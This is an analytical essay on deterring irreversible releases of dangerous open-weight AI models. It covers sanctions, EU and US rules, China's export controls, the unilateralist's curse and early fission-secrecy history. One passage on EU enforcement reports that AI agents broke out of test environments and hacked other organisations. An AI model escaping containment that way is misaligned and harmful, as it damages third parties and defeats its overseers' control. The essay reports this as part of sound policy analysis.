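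The harm from a release has one advantage over a threat, because it occurs without anyone deciding to impose it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defector suffers later only if the other player retaliates. But a developer that expects a rival to publish an equivalent model next month will ignore most of the harm $h$, since it would suffer that harm anyway.

The formula also overstates how well sanctions deter, because it assumes that they last forever. A single fine $F$ adds only $qF$ to the limit, so at $\delta=0.9$ it would have to be 10 to deter as well as a permanent sanction of 1 per period. If the sanctioning government loses interest after three periods, the limit in the illustration is about 3.4 instead of 7.

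### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Sanctions also burden the government that imposes them. Pressure on Syria after the Ghouta chemical attack at least led it to give up its declared stockpile, but a publisher of weights has nothing comparable to surrender. A government could at most get the publisher to help defend against the model or make a promise about future ones.

A government that considers only the current release therefore has little reason to punish the developer. A developer that foresees this will assume that $q$ is close to zero, so the threat will not deter it. Game theorists call a threat "not credible" when the player who made it would prefer not to carry it out when the time came.

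Criminal law mostly copes with the same difficulty. Courts imprison murderers even though this does not bring back the victim, partly to deter other people and partly because the law requires it. Governments could make sanctions for dangerous releases credible in a similar way by fixing the penalties in advance and giving enforcement to an agency that would look weak if it let an obvious case go. Punishing an irreversible release can therefore still be worthwhile, but only for its effect on future decisions by other developers and by the same developer about its next model.

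Another obstacle to punishment is that the punishing country's own companies may want to use the model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. Chemical weapons had no commercial customers to lobby against sanctions on Syria.

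### The European Union's powers

The European Union has the most developed set of penalties. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly those capable of very large-scale harm. These providers must test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers still have these duties if they publish a model under an open licence, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Some open-source models are exempt from certain documentation rules, but models with systemic risk are not.

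The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may first hold talks with the provider, and can make any resulting commitments legally binding. A provider could fully comply for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it could only stop distributing the files in Europe.

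The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Every company with a turnover below €500 million therefore faces the same maximum of €15 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also lists ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 as grounds for a fine. The breach has to be intentional or negligent, so a developer that did the required tests and published in good faith might owe nothing, even if the model later turned out to be dangerous.

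These fines are for breaking duties of care, none of which is a plain ban on publishing dangerous weights. They are also one-off payments, which deter less than the permanent sanction in the formula. When an act is irreversible, the power to intervene beforehand is more useful. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If it found a serious problem then, a restriction could still keep the weights private.

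The Commission has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission did not name them. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

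The most advanced cases concern closed models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, though the Commission's spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the act applies to these cases. The Commission is not yet publicly known to have fined a developer for publishing weights or ordered one to withdraw them, so developers can only guess at $q$.

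### American state law and liability

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Civil penalties go up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of that size, and the law does not forbid them to publish weights. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that no released Chinese model had reached that level by 20 October 2026, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much. The law therefore seems not to cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry American officials, and even if it did, a penalty would be difficult to collect in China.

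Liability could in principle deter more than a fixed fine. If victims could sue a developer for damage that its published model helped to cause, the developer would bear part of the cost of that damage. In the formula, liability raises $h$ by an amount that grows with the harm. Developers would then have a reason to think most carefully about the models that could do the most damage.

A cyberattack victim who sued the developer, for example, would have to show that the attacker used that developer's model, that the attack would have been harder without it, and that the developer had been careless. The developer can also argue that the attacker's crime, not the release, caused the loss. Courts have not settled how these arguments apply to published weights. A developer also cannot pay more than it owns, so liability deters poorly when the possible harm far exceeds its assets.

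### Market access and reputation

A government that cannot fine a foreign developer can still shut it out of markets or cut off its supplies. The United States has taken some such steps against Chinese AI companies. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes bans on buying Chinese models with public money. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. Zhou found that, by mid-October 2026, the department had not put any open-weight developer on the list over distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

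Under a tougher measure that took effect on 19 November, the Commerce Department requires licences for certain data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Reuters reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times, that the rule could push the release of Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely.

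These burdens are real, but they do little to enforce a release norm. The rule applies to a Chinese company whether it publishes its weights or keeps them private. A burden that a developer bears either way doesn't affect its choice between the two, so it adds nothing to $s$. The same is true of the accusations made in July by Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, that Moonshot had illegally acquired advanced Nvidia chips and improperly extracted data from American models. Moonshot could have done both and kept Kimi K3 closed. Publishing may have drawn Washington's attention, which would be a burden of release, but Moonshot could not have avoided the stated charges by withholding the weights.

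Releasing model weights currently helps a developer's reputation. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers have given up revenue by publishing their models and have gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world in return. Even critics of dangerous releases praise open models in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July post for the company that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". A developer could therefore lose reputation only by releasing a model that people agreed was too dangerous, and people have not agreed on that about any release so far.

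### The American decision on testing

The American debate in the summer of 2026 shows what happens to $q$ when a developer and the government that wants to restrain it are in different countries. After Kimi K3 appeared, some officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and the Trump administration weighed sanctions against the developers. Supporters of open models suspected commercial motives behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for more scrutiny. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned that scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, with rules presented as safety measures protecting the biggest companies from competition.

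Amodei opposed a ban, although it would have hurt his competitors. He argued that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so stopping those businesses from using a model does nothing about misuse. A ban might have reduced $B$ by taking some American customers away from Moonshot, but Amodei's objection is strong because the people most likely to misuse the weights could still have downloaded them.

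Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. An executive order in June had set up only a voluntary programme, in which companies would submit advanced models to the government before release. White House officials met the companies privately on 4 August to explain how it would work. Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the tests, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

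Other reports support this but describe the scope of the exemption differently. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who told POLITICO that the policy would not apply to open-weight models at all. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) say that it exempts American ones. The accounts are consistent if the exemption covers open-weight models from every country. The exemption is well attested, but all these accounts rely on unnamed sources and no official text confirms it. The White House had not published the framework and reportedly did not intend to.

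Even without an exemption, the programme could not have stopped Moonshot, because testing was voluntary even for American companies and a Chinese company could have declined. The United States can regulate American buyers, chips and firms that host models, but it has no authority to order a company in Beijing not to upload a file. For a Chinese developer that has few American customers and can get its chips elsewhere, $q$ and $s$ are small, and the limit on $B$ in the illustration falls back towards 2.

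Oddly, the programme also leaves open-weight models untested, even though nobody can withdraw them after release. Xinhua reports that it covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, whose developers can still restrict or withdraw them if someone discovers a problem. The administration had an understandable reason, since open models still trailed the best closed ones, and Xinhua adds that officials might review them later if their capabilities jumped. But that review would have to come before the release of the more capable model, and officials could easily first learn of the jump from the release itself.

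Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation might be possible, because China has its own reasons to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

### What the developer's own government can do

The Chinese government, unlike the American government, can stop a Chinese developer before it publishes. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. The draft would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests: $10^{26}$ computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten models.

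A licence requirement suits an irreversible act much better than a fine, because officials decide before the weights are released. But officials designed these controls mainly to protect intellectual property and state security, and may have little interest in limiting harm to people abroad. The draft also provides for automatic licences for open-source releases, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). If the final version keeps this provision, developers would have to tell the government about a release, but officials might have little room to refuse it.

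The only part already in force is a temporary duty to register certain technology exports in advance. It applies, for example, when a company licenses model weights to users abroad, but the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes which activities it covers as unsettled. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. The consultation closed on 15 November, and in early December another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the controls as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

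The draft exempts technology that is already public, including through open-source release. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to rush the release of models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final. Kimi K3, which has more than two trillion parameters, is already exempt. GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion, would also be exempt if Z.ai published the weights in time. Announcing a ban on gas weapons doesn't create this problem, because using gas before the ban starts gives a state no right to use it afterward.

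## Why can one developer's judgement decide the outcome for everyone?

Fines and market bans deter developers that would knowingly publish a dangerous model for their own gain, but they do much less to deter one that believes its model is safe. When several developers could each publish a model of similar ability, one of them will usually be more optimistic about safety than the rest. If that developer publishes, the capability becomes public even if all the others hold back. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

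In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. He may be neither selfish nor reckless, since the discovery could also help people develop defences.

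### How honest mistakes add up

The model has $N$ agents, any of which can go ahead with an initiative alone. All of them want to act only if the initiative would be good overall, so they would agree if they knew its true value, $V^*$. But each has only an estimate, which equals $V^*$ plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero, so no agent is biased. Each agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive.

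Suppose the initiative is harmful, so $V^*$ is negative. An agent goes ahead by mistake if its error is large enough to make the estimate positive. If $F(x)$ is the chance that an error is no larger than $x$, the chance of this mistake is

$$p = 1 - F(-V^*).$$

The initiative stays undone only if all $N$ agents avoid the mistake. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

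If $V^*=-1$ and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1), $p$ is about 0.159, so each agent judges correctly 84% of the time. But the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five, and 82% with ten.

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. Bidders who don't know what an item is worth make different estimates, and the highest bidder often wins because it has overestimated the value. The highest estimate also determines the outcome when any agent can act alone. With five agents and the errors above, that estimate is on average about 1.16 above the true value, although the average estimate is correct. Adding agents makes the highest estimate less accurate, even though it makes the group's average more accurate.

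The curse matters most when the harm is real but open to dispute. If $V^*$ were $-3$ and the errors stayed the same size, there would be only a 13% chance that at least one of a hundred agents went ahead. So the model doesn't imply that someone will always publish, however terrible the harm. But the errors may be larger when the possible harm is extreme. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. If the errors were three times as large, an initiative with $V^*=-3$ would be as likely to go ahead as one with $V^*=-1$ was before.

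### How breaches add up

Breaches of a use taboo add up differently from breaches of a release norm, whatever causes them. Suppose ten actors each have a 95% chance of complying in any year, independently of one another. A use taboo would then have an average of one violator every two years. That would be a terrible record, but every government that complied would still spare the people it might have attacked.

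Suppose the ten actors are developers, each with a model that poses the same danger. Their norm keeps the capability private only if all ten comply. The chance of this is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, for one year and $0.95^{30}$, or 21%, for three years. For the norm to have a 90% chance of lasting three years, each developer's probability of complying would have to be about 99.65% a year.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives economists' terms for this difference. A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group, and economists usually assume that its total amount is the sum of what the members contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available is only the smallest contribution:

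$$X=\min(x_1,x_2,\ldots,x_N).$$

A capability stays private only if every developer who has it withholds it, so the outcome depends mostly on the developer most likely to publish. Restraint in using weapons is closer to a sum, in which each party's restraint adds to the total benefit. For example, if nine developers each have a 99% chance of complying with a norm against release this year and a tenth has a 50% chance, the norm has a 46% chance of lasting the year. Perfect compliance by the nine would raise this only to 50%. Efforts to strengthen the norm should therefore concentrate on the developers most likely to publish, even if the others are easier to persuade.

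The weakest-link rule also discourages shirking, because nobody else can make up for a missing contribution. Under the usual rule, where contributions add up, people can leave the work to others. Hirshleifer predicted that people would shirk less under the weakest-link rule, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments. A developer that knows its restraint is indispensable therefore has more reason to hold back than it would under the usual rule.

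The same reasoning also makes restraint fragile. *From weakest-link to best-shot: Correction* (Hirshleifer, 1985) showed that nobody in such a group will contribute more than the least generous member, since anything extra is wasted. Once one developer has published a dangerous model, the others achieve little by withholding equivalent ones.

### The value of waiting

A developer that is unsure about a model can often wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the same choice for wild land. A government that preserves a valley this year can still develop it next year, but it cannot restore the wilderness once the valley is developed. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's worth, preserving it has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. This is true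 even if the government is not averse to risk.

Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

Suppose a release would be worth +20 if the model is safe and −50 if it is dangerous, and there is an 80% chance that it is safe. The expected value of releasing it is $0.8\times20-0.2\times50=6$, so a developer that had to choose today between publishing the model and withholding it permanently should publish. But if a few months of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, the developer could wait and publish only if the model was safe. Waiting would have an expected value of $0.8\times18=14.4$.

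Waiting is therefore worth 8.4 more than publishing at once. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this net gain from quasi-option value, which measures only what learning adds once the developer has decided to wait. Quasi-option value is 10 in this example, because a developer that waited, learned nothing and then published would expect only 4.4. The net gain is smaller because it also subtracts the 1.6 lost by delaying.

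The test doesn't have to be very good. If it passes every safe model but misses a share $m$ of dangerous ones, waiting is worth $14.4-10m$, which is more than 6 as long as $m$ is below 0.84, so even a test that caught only one dangerous model in five would justify the delay. The numbers are invented, but the result is typical when the possible loss is large and delay does little harm.

Waiting is worth less if a rival might publish in the meantime. If nine rivals have equivalent models, and each has a 5% chance of publishing before the tests are finished, there is a 37% chance that at least one will do so and decide the outcome for everyone. If a rival's early release has an expected value of 6, the expected value of waiting is about 11.3. Waiting is still much better for the world than publishing at once, but the developer has a private reason to hurry because it may lose customers and credit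 to a rival.

Another problem is that some information may arrive only after release. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn more whether or not anyone developed the land. Testers can learn a lot about a model before release, and a developer can learn more by offering hosted access or watching how people misuse weaker open models, but none of this fully shows what thousands of people will do with the weights. If a developer could learn something important only by publishing, waiting to learn it would be pointless.

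The wait between hosted access and release of the weights also has to be long enough for the developer to learn something. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it began offering hosted access. A crude flaw might show up in that time, but eleven days is too short for much evidence of real misuse to accumulate.

### Do AI developers fit the model?

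Several developers reach similar capabilities at about the same time. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on questions about the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biological work. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. This is one set of questions, but it shows that at least three companies could have made that level of biological knowledge publicly available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the decision to release rests solely on the developers' judgement.

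Developers often make this judgement with little evidence. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family had all four kinds of evaluation that they consider appropriate for such models, and most had none. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, poor testing means larger errors. If better tests halved the errors, the chance that at least one of five developers would publish a model with $V^*=-1$ would fall from 58% to 11%, without the developers having to agree on anything.

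Even good tests of a model's abilities would leave the value of releasing it open to dispute. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. If sophisticated attackers can steal or copy a capability while small hospitals and volunteer programmers cannot, withholding may slow defenders more than attackers. Commey compares four release policies in a mathematical model, and each is best under some assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing weights with safeguards does best in 44% of cases, and keeping the model under controlled access in 18%. The share for controlled access falls to 8% when the inputs vary over narrower ranges and rises to 32% over wider ones. Nobody has measured the most important inputs, so informed people can reasonably disagree about whether a release would do more good than harm.

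AI developers' errors are probably correlated, because developers read the same research, use the same benchmarks and hire from one another. If the correlation between any two developers' errors were 0.5, the chance that at least one of five would publish the harmful model would be about 41%, compared with 58% if their errors were independent. If their errors were identical, it would be 16%, the same as for a single developer.

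Correlated errors are reassuring only if they are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that the whole field underestimates the dangers of open models, partly because users can easily remove the safeguards. The essay doesn't measure how far off developers' judgements are. Suppose all five developers shared an optimistic bias of 1, so that a model with $V^*=-1$ looked neutral to them on average. The chance that at least one would publish it would then be 97%. A majority vote wouldn't correct this shared mistake, since it would approve the release half the time.

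Developers also have private motives, which *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the 2016 article, treats as a separate cause of bad decisions. If the private benefit leads each developer to publish at estimates as low as −0.5, the chance that at least one of five publishes rises from 58% to 84%.

Commercial motives can also make a developer too restrictive. According to Commey, a company that sells hosted access profits from restriction, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate. National ambition also affects these judgements. An industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026) argues that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem. Someone who accepts that will value an American release more than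 an identical Chinese one, whereas in the model the value of a release doesn't depend on who makes it.

The problem gets worse over time because a developer that withholds weights can still release them later. If five developers each reconsidered every year, and their errors were independent each time, the chance that at least one would publish the harmful model within three years would be about 93%. Real developers don't start afresh each year, and what they learn may make them more careful. But managers and finances change, and a single decision to publish overrides every earlier decision to withhold.

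The number of developers able to match a given model also grows as training gets cheaper. Under the original assumptions, going from four developers to eight raises the chance of a harmful release from 50% to 75%, and sixteen developers raise it to 94%. Nobody seems to have tracked over time how many developers can reach a given level of danger, so these figures show only how sensitive the result is to the number of developers. A release norm is most useful while few developers have a capability, because each additional one makes restraint harder to sustain.

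### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They suggest several ways to follow it, and the table applies some of them to five agents whose errors are independent and standard normal. The harmful initiative has $V^*=-1$ and the beneficial one has $V^*=+1$.

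| How the agents decide | Chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Each acts only if its estimate exceeds 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They share and average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any one of them can veto | Under 0.1% | 42% |

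Sharing evidence works best in theory, but it takes time, and the agents may not know who the others are. Sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous, as when a developer would have to tell its rivals exactly how its model helps someone make a pathogen. Even people who have seen the same evidence can disagree.

Agents who can't communicate can require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the initiative's possible values and the errors in agents' estimates both follow a standard normal distribution. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four.

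An agent's choice matters only if everyone else holds back, since otherwise the initiative goes ahead anyway. Each agent should therefore ask what the initiative is worth assuming its own estimate is the highest. Suppose one of two agents has an estimate of 0.54. Because the errors are as large as the real differences in value, about half of any estimate is error, so the expected value based on this estimate alone is 0.27. But if the other agent holds back, its estimate must be lower, which reduces the expected value to zero. An agent should therefore hold back if its estimate is below 0.54.

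Careful bidders do the same when they offer less than they think an item is worth. A norm of adjusting in this way could also sustain itself without fines. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that if identical agents with the same goals all follow the best common strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. The proof no longer applies when developers have commercial motives, since a company can gain from a release that makes the world worse off.

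Thresholds also work well only if everyone uses them. If four of the five agents act only on an estimate above 1 and the fifth acts on any positive estimate, the chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead is 23%, about twice what it would be if all five used the threshold. Working out the right threshold also requires a good guess at the number of agents and the size of their errors. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually do this calculation, but a developer doesn't need exact numbers to see that it should be more cautious when many others could publish and haven't.

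Agents can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to someone else, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest agent decide would remove the curse, though nobody would accept such a rule. Existing laws and customs are more plausible authorities, but national laws would leave governments with the same problem. If Chinese developers defer to China's government and American developers to the US government, whichever government views a release most favourably decides for everyone.

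Under a majority vote, one unusually optimistic developer can't decide the result alone. If a vote is impossible, a developer can imagine one and publish only if it expects that most of the others able to publish would approve. This works less well if every developer assumes the others think as it does, but it still restrains a developer that knows it is unusually optimistic.

Deciding who should vote is harder. Restricting the vote to developers that could publish an equivalent model might skew it towards release, because a company that thought such models too dangerous may never have built one. It would also exclude nearly everyone whom misuse could harm. Yet a wider vote would include people who know little about the model, and competitors that sell closed models. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether to count the vote of a member that intends to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding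 that vote would be fairer to members who accept the outcome, but the excluded member's cooperation matters most to a release norm.

Giving every member a veto causes the opposite problem. When every member must agree, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and in the table the beneficial initiative goes ahead only 42% of the time. In Norse mythology, the dead god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess's refusal keeps him there. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council as a real example. Lost benefits matter too, and AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create a new "digital feudalism".

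Wrongly withholding a model is the less serious mistake, however, because the group can reconsider its decision, and this justifies some bias towards caution. If four of the five agents had to approve, the harmful initiative would go ahead 0.3% of the time and the beneficial one 82% of the time. A group that reviewed its refusals would later recover some of the benefits it had missed.

### Is acting alone usually harmful?

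Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the historical support for their principle is mixed. Dissidents and mavericks achieved much of what people now regard as progress, often when most of their contemporaries disapproved. In the 2013 version, they admit that the principle has the embarrassing implication that Galileo should perhaps have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun.

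One reply is that people remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. Another is that past societies punished dissent so heavily that the curse may have helped offset excessive conformity. The 2013 version also suggests that many acts of scientific independence may have amounted to one large gamble on the benefits of science, which succeeded by luck. If earlier generations were lucky, people should adopt the principle now, but if society still suppresses useful dissent, adopting it could make things worse.

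Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, is a difficult case for the principle. Most people cleared to read the documents would presumably have voted against publishing them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have approved. But the outsiders could not have judged the documents without seeing them, and showing them the documents would itself have been a leak. Release decisions are easier in this respect because a developer can let independent testers examine a model without publishing its weights.

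Ellsberg's case also shows that conformity can protect powerful groups. The 2013 version gives the example of a criminal cartel, which society would prefer to see break up. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, similarly warns that closed models leave a few companies to decide who gets access and at what price. If those companies also decided together which models anyone could publish, they could use the principle to keep out competitors. An agreement among developers is therefore less trustworthy than a decision that includes independent experts and the public.

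*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and rejects a general principle of conformity. It argues that friends, employers and governments already pressure people not to act alone, and that finding better ways of doing things is hard enough. It accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need special care, but says that people already understand the dangers there and that those who want restraint should point to specific harms.

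This is good advice for a release norm, which should cover specific dangerous capabilities and leave most open models alone. But the dangers of AI models are less widely understood than those of weapons, as the dispute over GLM-5.3 showed. Readers who replied to the essay also objected that new technologies increasingly have irreversible effects. Other astronomers could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong, but a developer who learns that a released model is dangerous can't recall its weights.

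Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks society often already deals with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of possible side effects, because many later tests will catch a dangerous drug. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, especially for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He named future AI as an example of all three.

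He also thought small companies needed to worry less than large ones, because regulators could more easily ban a small company's harmful product afterwards. That doesn't hold for open weights, because a small developer's files can spread as widely as a large company's, and there is no later testing stage where someone can stop them.

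## What happened when people tried to prevent earlier one-time disclosures?

Long before anyone worried about model weights, people tried to prevent other irreversible disclosures, first of physics results, bomb designs and altered viruses, and later of several early AI models. Most of the well-known attempts failed to keep the disputed item private. Afterward, some groups got better at restraint, while others stopped trying.

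### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In 1935, when the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard only suspected that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, he suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

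The question became urgent in January 1939, when news spread that uranium nuclei could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it could start a chain reaction and possibly make a bomb possible. Szilard, by then in New York, proposed secrecy to Enrico Fermi of Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris. As Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. He told Joliot that a cable might follow. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission did release neutrons.

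The number of neutrons mattered more, since it determined whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. The Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission. After a long argument, Fermi accepted the majority's wish to delay publication, and Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

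Joliot answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. When Szilard pressed him, he cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". He disliked secrecy in principle, and his team feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. A mistaken news release had also led them to think the main facts were already public in America. They also found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks they might have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

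Joliot's French team believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. The team saw competition as a reason to hurry, because restraint seemed futile if somebody else was bound to publish. According to the theory of the unilateralist's curse, having many competitors is instead a reason for extra caution.

Columbia then published as well. The self-censorship effort largely collapsed when Joliot refused, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history. The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

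Nobody punished Joliot or had the authority to, yet within about a year physicists were keeping more important secrets. In early 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow them down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the measurement. But George Pegram, a senior colleague who had called secrecy hopeless the year before, asked Fermi to keep quiet, and he did. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart says only that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

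Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that in effect explained how to make plutonium. But two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process in June 1940, because they had not noticed its connection with fission. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Meanwhile, Gregory Breit, who chaired a committee of the National Research Council, was asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised that the papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee was censoring all American fission research, without a government order.

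Breit proposed much the same bargain that Joliot had turned down. But France was falling to the German army, so few people still doubted the danger, and the request now came from an established insider with access to every editor. Secrecy was also still useful, because a bomb required many discoveries and the French had published only some of them.

Withholding research can also draw attention to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

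### A magazine article and a smuggling network

By 1979 five governments had tested hydrogen bombs, and none had published how the weapon works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, worked out the basic design from public sources and interviews for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the magazine's staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite, and that undermining that secrecy was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb.

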